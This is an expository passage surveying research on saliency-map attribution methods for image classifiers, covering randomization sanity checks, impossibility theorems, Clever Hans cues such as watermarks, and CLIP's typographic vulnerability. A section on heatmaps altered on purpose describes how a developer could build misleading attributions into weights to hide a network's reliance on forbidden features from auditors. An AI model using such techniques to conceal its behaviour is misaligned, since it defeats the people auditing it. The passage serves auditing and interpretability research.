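| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
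|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | signs change, but the object stays visible | signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also stayed almost the same with random weights. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that guided backpropagation failed again in a separate test on 1,000 ImageNet images, as did a stricter variant called RectGrad.

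The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 9 and 9, and the last two belong to a digit. Two untrained networks have gradients of (1, −2, 2, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 2). Multiplying by the brightness gives the maps (0, 0, 18, −9) and (0, 0, −9, 18). The maps have opposite signs at both digit pixels, but if we take absolute values, both show a bright digit on a blank background.

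In Inception v3, the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights, while the bird remained recognisable in the heatmap. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also traced the similarity to the multiplication, which carries the structure of the input into the map, and found that conclusions from images did not transfer directly to text. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that the correlation for both methods stayed around 0.5 even when the whole network was random, but fell to nearly zero for methods that remove features and measure the effect.

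### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Convolution can produce edges in a heatmap without any training. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that applies one random 3 by 3 filter, then a ReLU, and sums the results. In a uniform area of the image, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so all the pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, so the gradient differs.

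Guided backpropagation strengthens this effect because it blocks negative signals on the way back. A filter with weights 1 and −1 over two pixels of brightness 9 and 2 outputs 7, so its ReLU is active. If the signal reaching it from above is 3 for one class and −3 for another, the ordinary gradient for the two pixels is (3, −3) for the first class and (−3, 3) for the second. Guided backpropagation gives (3, −3) for the first and (0, 0) for the second. So whenever this filter adds anything to the map, it adds a bright pixel on the left and a dark one on the right, as in the image. With hundreds of filters and many routes back from the score, some positive signal gets through almost everywhere, and the sum looks like the photograph.

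Nie, Zhang and Patel developed a theory of this behaviour in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), concluding that guided backpropagation and an older relative, DeconvNet, essentially recover part of the image, a process unrelated to the network's decision. Their theory explains how these methods can produce the clearest pictures while distinguishing poorly between classes.

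Heatmaps can also stop depending on the class when a method passes relevance back only through positive contributions, as the LRP variant LRP-z⁺ does. Suppose that every layer has two units. The first unit's relevance always splits 70:30 between the two units below, and the second unit's splits 40:60. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance on the first unit, (1, 0), and an explanation of class B starts with (0, 1). One layer down, they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Two layers down, they are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.3 and then 0.09. After ten layers it is less than 0.00001, and the two heatmaps are practically identical. If some of the shares are negative, the difference need not shrink.

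### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task can produce these failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background, so a heatmap for an untrained network may highlight the digit, just as a correct heatmap for a trained network does. The two maps then agree even if the attribution method is sound.

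They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name what was added, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

In another task, each image paired two small photographs, one from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always that of the photograph from the first group, here "espresso". A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 77%. In the example heatmaps for this network, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. With an untrained network, or one trained only on ordinary ImageNet labels, both methods highlighted both photographs.

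These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. However, they rely on visual inspection of example maps, and they do not make the method more useful for an ordinary photograph of a single object, where one still could not tell from the heatmap whether the network was trained.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two faults in the test itself. Several of them had developed LRP, whose credibility the test could undermine, but their main arguments are mathematical and readers can check them.

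The first fault is that noise gets a good score. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Identical patches give 1. Unrelated patches have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to 0, the result that the test rewards. A program that ignored the network and painted random dots each time would therefore do almost perfectly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

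The second fault is that the test randomizes layers from the top down, leaving the early layers intact until late. If the early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether trained or random. An accurate heatmap should leave the lake blank in both cases. When Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 and randomized the rest, much of the structure in the LRP heatmaps survived.

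Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the next layer is randomized. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of positive values, and every value in the first is at least ten times any value in the second. A theorem shows that if a unit in the next layer gets random weights, the chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one is at most about 3%. In a ResNet, skip connections preserve even more of the original signal. Randomizing one late layer of a ResNet-34 left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so a completely new heatmap would have misrepresented the change.

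Binder and colleagues also compared the random-weights test with one that changes the image instead of the network. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest attribution scores and recorded how fast the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP identified influential regions better than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the one from the random-weights test.

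Success on the blurring test does not prove that guided backpropagation explains the decision. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so blurring its outlines would probably lower the score whatever method had located them. An edge detector would have been a useful control. The two tests measure different things, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomization test only to check whether a heatmap changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

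### Repairing the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before making the comparison. This made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse, as expected if noise had helped them, and barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for only a small part of the gap.

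Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes:

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original heatmap, ê the one from the random network, and ξ the entropy of the distribution of scores. Suppose 70% of the original scores fall into one of four ranges and 10% into each of the others. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.94. If the scores of the random network's heatmap are spread evenly over the four ranges, its entropy is 1.39, and the result is 0.47. Higher values are better.

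Under this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 result. No method was best on all the networks and data sets. Every method passed the yes-or-no test because its heatmap changed to some degree, but all scored poorly in absolute terms.

Efficient MPRT also has a weakness, because it measures entropy, which depends on how often each score occurs but not on where. If randomizing the network moved the whole highlighted area from the dog to the sofa, the entropy would stay the same and the method would score 0, even though the explanation had changed completely.

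Hedström and colleagues also measured the tests' reliability by checking whether their results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Efficient MPRT averaged 0.65 over their sixteen settings, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and the original MPRT 0.61. In some settings the original did better than one of its replacements. The improvements are too small to justify fine distinctions between attribution methods.

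Researchers still use both the original MPRT and its newer versions. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses the original to check that a new method depends on the learned weights. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a comparison on satellite and aerial images, uses Efficient MPRT and a test that compares the heatmap for the correct class with one for another class. The second test directly addresses the loss of class information, but it relies on SSIM, so noise can improve its score too.

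Passing the layer-by-layer test shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights, possibly in ways unrelated to the decision. A program that used the weights only to seed a random pattern would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs this test on a vision transformer and goes too far in inferring from the low similarity that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

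Small changes to a method can also make it pass a test it had failed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a version of gradient times input and LRP that uses the gradients for all classes instead of only the chosen one, and sets irrelevant pixels to zero. These changes may well improve the maps, but passing the test cannot establish that they do.

### What nobody can infer from the scores

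Even a heatmap that depends on the network exactly as intended may not answer the question people have. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied questions about how the output changes when a feature changes, such as whether brightening an area would raise the score for "ski resort", or whether the network responds at all to small changes in a watermark on an X-ray.

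Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness, the property from the previous section that fixes the total of the scores. If there are several baselines, their average output takes the place of f(x′).
- Linearity: if the network's output is a sum of separate functions, each using one feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole network.

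Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the standard software version of Shapley values, have both properties, which are therefore compatible. The theorem limits what one can infer from the scores of a method that has both, though Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a conflict between desirable properties.

It also needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question. A black baseline does so when the question is about making a bright pixel slightly brighter or darker. Second, the set of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line segments outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this when the behaviour itself consists of straight-line segments. Linear models do not, and the usual attribution methods identify their behaviour correctly.

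The proof constructs two networks that behave differently near the image but receive the same score. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8 and the baseline is 0. We want to know whether the output rises or falls as the brightness x goes from 0.7 to 0.9. Let the first network output x − 0.8 in this range and the second output 0.8 − x. Both output 0 at the pixel's actual brightness, but the first network's output rises with x and the second's falls.

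Outside the range, both functions can take any values, so let each follow a straight line from its value at 0.7 down to −3 at the baseline. By completeness, the attribution is 0 − (−3) = 3 for both. In a photograph with many pixels, the rest of the network can be a sum of functions of the other pixels, and by linearity this pixel still gets 3.

Someone who sees only the 3 has to treat the two networks alike. Suppose they answer "falls" with probability h. They are right about the first network with probability 1 − h and about the second with probability h. These add up to 1, just as they would if the person had ignored the heatmap and tossed a coin. Since sensitivity and specificity here mean the worst performance over all networks of each kind, the theorem states that

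specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The number 3 was arbitrary. Changing the value at the baseline can give both networks a score of 0, −3 or any other number. A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output does not depend on the feature.

The AND and OR networks of the previous section are a small example, since they got equal scores from Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. The plain gradient distinguishes them, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always can if the changes are small enough. The theorem does not directly cover removing a feature completely, because removal sets the feature to its baseline value. But AND and OR show that equal scores can also hide a difference in the effect of removal.

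### How bad is it for real networks?

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is more general. One is a calculation for the simple functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction of change at x = 1 in 25% to 50% of cases.

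They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tables and three image collections. They changed individual features by up to 10% of their range in either direction and recorded the real effect on the output. They then tested how well the attribution scores predicted whether increasing a feature raises the output and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images.

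The image results are weaker evidence against heatmaps than they seem, because the features tested were single pixels, ten per image, whereas people read a heatmap for its bright regions. A method could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still locate a logo. The theorem also extends to groups of features, but these experiments did not test how often the problem occurs for whole regions in trained networks.

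*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies to strongly correlated features. Suppose snow and ski lifts nearly always appear together, and two equally accurate networks differ in that one relies more on snow and the other more on lifts. A faithful ranking must put snow first for one network and lifts first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same for both will be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. If retraining produces a different heatmap, the method is therefore not necessarily at fault.

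### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the network on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to find out whether a pixel matters within a certain range, one can set it to random values in that range and see whether the output changes.

This works if the output cannot change arbitrarily fast. Let L be the largest possible rate of change, δ the width of the range, and ε the smallest effect worth detecting. If the output deviates by ε at some point, it cannot return to zero immediately, so it must also deviate at nearby points. By their formula, n random values detect the effect with probability

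1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five values are enough for a probability of 92%. There are no false alarms, because changing the pixel never changes the output of a network that ignores it.

The number of runs required rises exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. Searching a whole photograph this way is impractical, but a specific question can take far fewer runs. For example, testing whether the label stays the same when snow is painted over the logo takes one additional run per photograph. The edit still has to look natural, or the result may reflect the kind of bias that Sridhar and colleagues measured with black squares.

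Heatmaps can still help in choosing which edits to try first.

### Heatmaps altered on purpose

Someone who wants to hide a network's behaviour can also manipulate its heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues cite such attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues, and Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that an attacker can produce an arbitrary map while barely changing the prediction.

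A network's gradients can change without changing its predictions on the images it receives. Suppose a hospital's scans all have a black border, so one corner pixel is always 0. Adding 100 times that pixel to the class score changes no predictions on these scans, but it raises the pixel's gradient by 100, which can make it the brightest point on the map. Similar changes spread over many pixels could shift the map's highlights from a hospital's logo to a tumour. Multiplying the gradient by the input would prevent this change to the map in the corner pixel example, because the pixel is 0, but the gradient would still depend partly on how the network responds to images it will never receive.

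Methods that cover parts of the image have a related weakness. A network can use a forbidden feature on intact images but learn to recognise the covered copies and give answers for them that don't reveal this. Sridhar and colleagues warn that such networks could conceal their use of attributes such as race or gender.

The randomization tests do not protect against a false heatmap that an attacker has built into the weights, because the heatmap disappears when the weights are randomized and the method therefore passes. An auditor needs to choose the attribution method and its baseline without telling the developer in advance, and to check the result with edited images that a network cannot easily distinguish from ordinary photographs.

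### Images with a known answer

Heatmaps are hard to judge because the right answer is not known. One common test measures how much of the attribution falls inside the outline of the labelled object, which is valid only if the network relies on that object. If a network instead recognises ski resorts by a logo, an accurate heatmap would highlight the logo, but the test would score it lower than one that wrongly highlighted the slope.

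Yona and Greenfeld's image pairs are better because the rule for the label makes one photograph relevant and the other irrelevant. But their network was wrong on almost a quarter of the test images, so it may have learned a different rule.

Even a perfect network can depend on an input that, on its own, carries no information about the label. Suppose one measurement, x₁, is the sum of a useful signal and some interference, and another, x₂, contains only the interference. The best prediction is x₁ − x₂, so a good network depends on x₂. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor. In a photograph, a translucent watermark over a dog's face could be a suppressor if the network has to subtract it to detect the face.

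Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so by their definition a high score for x₂ is a mistake. The same score is correct if the heatmap is meant to describe the network's calculation. A benchmark's designers therefore have to specify whether a correct heatmap describes the data or the network.

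Comparing several networks on the same images avoids part of this dispute, since a heatmap should at least differ between a network that had a reason to use a feature in training and one that had none. Clark and colleagues made this comparison with watermarks. Whether the watermark was visible explained more than 45% of the variation in how much attribution its area received, while its relationship to the label in training explained at most 3%.

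## Finding out that a network relies on a spurious cue

People most often recommend heatmaps for catching spurious cues. In the best-known success, heatmaps revealed that a classifier recognised horses by a tag in the corner of the picture, which is why Clark and colleagues chose watermarks for their comparison. Test accuracy doesn't reveal such cues, because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and contain the same cue. The errors appear when the classifier is used on photographs from elsewhere.

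### The horse and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a convolutional network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small image patches for a simple classifier. Both recognised horses with high accuracy.

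In their LRP heatmaps for the same photograph, most of the relevance lay on the horse and its rider for the network, but on the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing this when the group first described the case in 2016.

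The researchers tested this suspicion by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". They call this reliance on a spurious cue Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

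The classifier that relied on the tag was therefore not a neural network, and the convolutional network trained for the same task did not use the tag. This makes the case slightly better evidence for heatmaps, because they highlighted the tag only for the classifier that used it. But the comparison is a weak control, since the two classifiers work very differently and LRP needs different rules for each.

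### Sorting heatmaps by the thousand

A person who looks at a few dozen heatmaps can easily miss a cue that appears in a small share of the photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps for a class into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every photograph of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar they are to one another, and link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours.
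4. Estimate how many well-separated groups the links form, and show a person examples from each group.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one common formula for the similarity between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

The constant σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the heatmaps diverge, and pairs that are not near neighbours get 0. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with the total of each row, the number of groups can be read from the eigenvalues of

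L = I − D⁻¹S.

For example, take six heatmaps in two groups of three, with a similarity of 1 between different heatmaps in the same group and 0 between groups. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. There is one zero for each group, and the jump after the second value (the eigengap) suggests that the network uses two strategies. With real heatmaps the groups overlap a little, so the first few eigenvalues are small instead of exactly zero.

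For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other things found at riding events. The other two groups showed the source tag, one in portrait and the other in landscape photographs.

SpRAy also revealed a spurious cue in the convolutional network. The heatmaps for "aeroplane" fell into distinct groups, and in one of them the relevance lay along the edge of the image. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the borders, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. The aeroplane case is therefore better evidence than the horse case that heatmaps can reveal an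 unsuspected cue in a neural network, provided someone sorts enough of them.

A follow-up, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), scales up the method by plotting the heatmaps as points on a plane, so a person can look for clusters by eye.

The separate groups for portrait and landscape photographs point to a weakness in SpRAy. It compares heatmaps position by position, so the same tag in a different place looks like a different strategy. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, expect a watermark that appears in several places to produce several clusters. Their method uses a segmentation model to outline named regions, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", and ranks the regions by average attribution.

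They tested it on networks that distinguish horses from zebras, after adding a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra training photographs. Once about 15% of the zebras had the mark, the watermark region clearly stood out in the rankings. Accuracy differed little between marked and clean test photographs until more than 25% of the zebras had it. A network that had learned only the watermark got 50% of the clean photographs right, no better than guessing. The problem showed up in the heatmaps before it showed up in accuracy. However, the researchers had included "watermark" in the list of regions they gave the segmentation model, and someone who did not suspect a watermark might have left it out.

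### One watermark, three training sets

A bright tag might stand out in a heatmap whether or not the classifier had learned to use it. To test this, Clark and colleagues made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent logo covered a fixed area near the top of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, the logo appeared on half of each, so it did not predict the label. The third had no logo. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three.

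The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher score for "dog" than a randomly chosen cat.

| Watermark in training | Tested with the mark mostly on dogs | Tested with the mark on half of each | Tested without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

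The AUROC of the networks in the first row fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the mark was equally common on cats and dogs, so these networks had learned to rely on the mark. If heatmaps reflect what a network has learned, the mark should be much brighter in these networks' heatmaps than in the others'.

Clark and colleagues computed heatmaps with Integrated Gradients, the related Gradient SHAP, two variants of LRP, and DeconvNet. They divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 for photographs without the watermark. For photographs with it, the ratio was about 2, whichever collection the network had been trained on. A simple edge filter gave similar results.

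The earlier figure of at most 3% for the effect of training comes from comparing only the first two kinds of network. When the networks that had never seen a watermark are included, training explains between 8% and 31% of the variation. But this difference would mislead anyone looking for spurious cues, because the watermark received more attribution in the heatmaps of these networks than in those of the others.

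Part of the effect seems to come from how the methods treat bright pixels. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The networks learned the task equally well, but with Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution of its area instead of raising it. This would be expected of methods that multiply by a pixel's value, or by its difference from a baseline of zero, because a bright logo has large values on one scale and small ones on the other. The researchers used the methods' default settings. A more suitable baseline might have reduced the problem, but it would not have removed it for DeconvNet and the other variant of LRP, which favoured the watermark on both scales.

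A second study used brightness as the spurious cue. The researchers darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. A network trained on these had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when the researchers darkened and lightened both classes equally often. With every method except DeconvNet, the share of attribution that went to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test photograph was, whether or not the network had learned the cue.

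### Were the heatmaps wrong?

The watermark may have been useful to the networks trained with it on half of each class, because it could be a suppressor, like the interference that a network subtracts in the earlier example.

Let x₁ again be signal + noise and x₂ the noise alone. The signal is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, and the noise is 0 or 1 equally often for both animals. When x₁ is 1, the animal could be a cat with noise or a dog without it, so a network that has only x₁ is right at most 75% of the time. A network that uses both inputs is always right.

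If the score for "dog" is x₁ − x₂, gradient times input gives x₂ an attribution of −1 whenever there is noise. This accurately describes the calculation, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the noise is more common in one class. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" the network by removing its access to x₂ would be unnecessary and could lower accuracy.

Another possible defence of the heatmaps is that the watermark did affect the networks' outputs. In the third row of the table, networks trained without the watermark had an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.85 when it appeared, instead of 0.90. A heatmap that highlights the mark may therefore correctly show what the network is sensitive to. The error is to infer that the network learned the mark as a clue to the class.

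The AUROC fell furthest when the mark was mostly on dogs. On average, the mark probably pushed these networks' scores towards "cat", because a push towards "dog" should have improved their results on that test. In the networks that had learned the spurious cue, the mark pushed the scores towards "dog". Heatmaps with positive and negative scores might have revealed this difference, but Clark and colleagues took absolute values before comparing the heatmaps. The signs of the scores also made a large difference in the randomization tests. Hinns and Martens let positive and negative scores within a region cancel out before they ranked the regions, which may be one reason their results followed the training data more closely.

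This second defence works less well for the networks trained with the mark on half of each class. Their AUROC was 0.89 on all three tests, yet their heatmaps highlighted the mark almost as much as those of the networks that relied on it. Suppression could explain this, if the networks detect the mark in order to subtract it. But even if every heatmap was accurate, the three kinds of network need different treatment. Those that relied on the mark need better training data, those trained with it on half of each class can stay as they are, and the third kind might benefit from some marked photographs. The brightness of the mark in a heatmap isn't enough to choose between these treatments, but the tests with the mark in different places distinguished the three kinds of network.

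Two other studies from 2026 are more favourable to heatmaps. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) present a method that looks for groups of pixels that jointly affect the score. They tested it on a classifier trained on handwritten digits with a decoy patch that correlated with the label. The method highlighted the patch, even though it uses a segmentation model that might have steered it towards the digit. The evidence is a single figure, and they did not compare the result with a network trained without the decoy. That control is essential after the watermark study, because a patch on a plain background stands out as much as a logo does.

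Delzer and Bender trained a network to tell smiling from unsmiling faces. Every photograph had a watermark, but it was usually bolder on the smiling faces. In the heatmaps they selected, a bold mark counted in favour of "smiling" and against "not smiling". These signs match the cue they had planted, which supports the idea that signed heatmaps contain information that absolute values discard.

Their main experiments compared ways of correcting networks that rely on a spurious cue, using little data and very few counterexamples. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which Bender had helped to develop. It adds images to the training set that differ from the originals just enough to change the network's answer. The result therefore supports the use of edited images more than the use of heatmaps.

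Most of the other correction methods require knowing which photographs contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could identify them. In an example with handwritten zeros, half of them red, it neatly separated the zeros the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. It did not work well with more complex features or with cues that had very few exceptions, the conditions under which a network is most likely to learn a spurious cue.

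### Cues that nobody suspects

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew where to look because they had planted the cue themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help someone who does not know what to look for. They planted three cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs.

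They first checked that each network had learned the cue. To compute a network's spurious score, they took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the associated class, added the cue, and measured the share that the network then assigned to that class. If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays changes the answer to "pre-puberty" for 180, the score is 0.9. They counted a network as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all the cues and classes were below 0.1.

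They then compared heatmaps for images with the tag to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, network relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
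| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the hand X-rays, which the network uses to estimate bone age, the heatmaps matched the ideal map better when the network used the tag. For the dogs, the match hardly differed between the two networks, and with the gradient method it was slightly better for the normal network. These false alarms fit with the watermark study of Clark and colleagues, although the methods and data differ. All four methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

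The researchers also compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network on images without the cue, the only images available to someone who has never come across it. They conclude that these heatmaps do not reliably reveal that a network relies on the cue. Their figures are hard to interpret. For every method except guided backpropagation, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the heatmaps did differ, but separately trained networks may differ in many ways unrelated to the cue. A user normally has only one of the two networks, and so has nothing to compare its heatmaps with.

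A study tested the question more directly with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were told that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue.

For classifiers that did rely on a cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, with or without the warning. The heatmaps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject a faulty classifier. The median was below 3 only among people who had received the warning and used a concept-based explanation, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user names in advance.

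Adebayo and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to check whether a network relies on a specific, visible cue that is already suspected. The images must contain the cue, and the heatmap must be for the class associated with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. It also proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation reveal reliance on spurious cues.

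### When the cue is missing from the photograph

A network can also misclassify an image because a cue is absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep, and trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows. The network often classified sheep as cows in the test photographs, which had no squares.

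Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one of these misclassified photographs. The real cause was the missing red square, which a heatmap cannot highlight because it is not in the photograph. At most, a method could mark an ordinary patch of grass in the corner, for instance if its baseline contained a red square, but anyone who chose that baseline would already know that the network relied on the square. Similarly, in the watermark study, a missing mark was evidence for "cat" in the networks that had learned the spurious cue, yet the empty area got no more attribution than the rest of the image.

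Bacha and George therefore looked for the cause in the training data. Their method first finds the training photographs with the greatest influence on a test photograph. It uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights, which indicates how the weights would have to change to reduce the error on one photograph. The influence of a training photograph is

cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train)),

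where L is the error and ∇ stands for this gradient. The value is close to 1 if a training step on one photograph would also reduce the error on the other, and negative if it would increase it. The method then computes how this value changes with each pixel of the training photograph, which gives a heatmap of that photograph instead of the test photograph.

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training photographs showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps highlighted the square. When the researchers increased the share of sheep photographs with a square, accuracy fell on sheep without one, and attribution to the square rose.

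They also tested the method by intervention on CIFAR-10. They kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that the method rated most influential, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network on the result for one step. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% of the pixels raised it by 0.083. The highlighted pixels therefore affected what the network learned about that test image. The method requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. Anyone who already suspects the square can instead paste one onto the misclassified sheep and see whether the answer changes.

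### Written words in CLIP

Unit interpretation can give researchers reason to suspect a spurious cue without any misclassified photograph or heatmap. In 2021, OpenAI published a study of units in the image network of a large, ResNet-50-based version of CLIP. The researchers looked at generated images and the photographs that activated each unit most. Many units responded to a theme in several forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, the comic-book character Spider-Man, and an image of the written word "spider".

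If a unit responds similarly to an object and to its written name, later stages may be unable to tell the two apart. The researchers checked how CLIP uses such units by fitting a simple classifier to their activations and reading from its weights which units contribute to each ImageNet class. From this, they predicted that writing on an object could change the network's answer.

CLIP has a finance unit that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Researchers used text to activate this unit and got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten labels often fooled the network too, so the attack requires only a pen and paper.

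A heatmap would probably have been less useful for discovering this problem. Someone would have needed a photograph with misleading text, and then would have had to notice that the heatmap highlighted the text. By interpreting the units, the researchers could work out what kind of photograph to make.

However, dollar signs presumably activate other units too, so the attack's success does not prove that it worked through the finance unit. Ablating that unit and rerunning the same picture would test this.

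Looking at units one by one can also miss something a network has learned. OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but found no unit for the city and no obvious combination of units, such as "California" and "city", that represented it. If a network used the look of San Francisco as a spurious cue, a list of its units might not reveal this.

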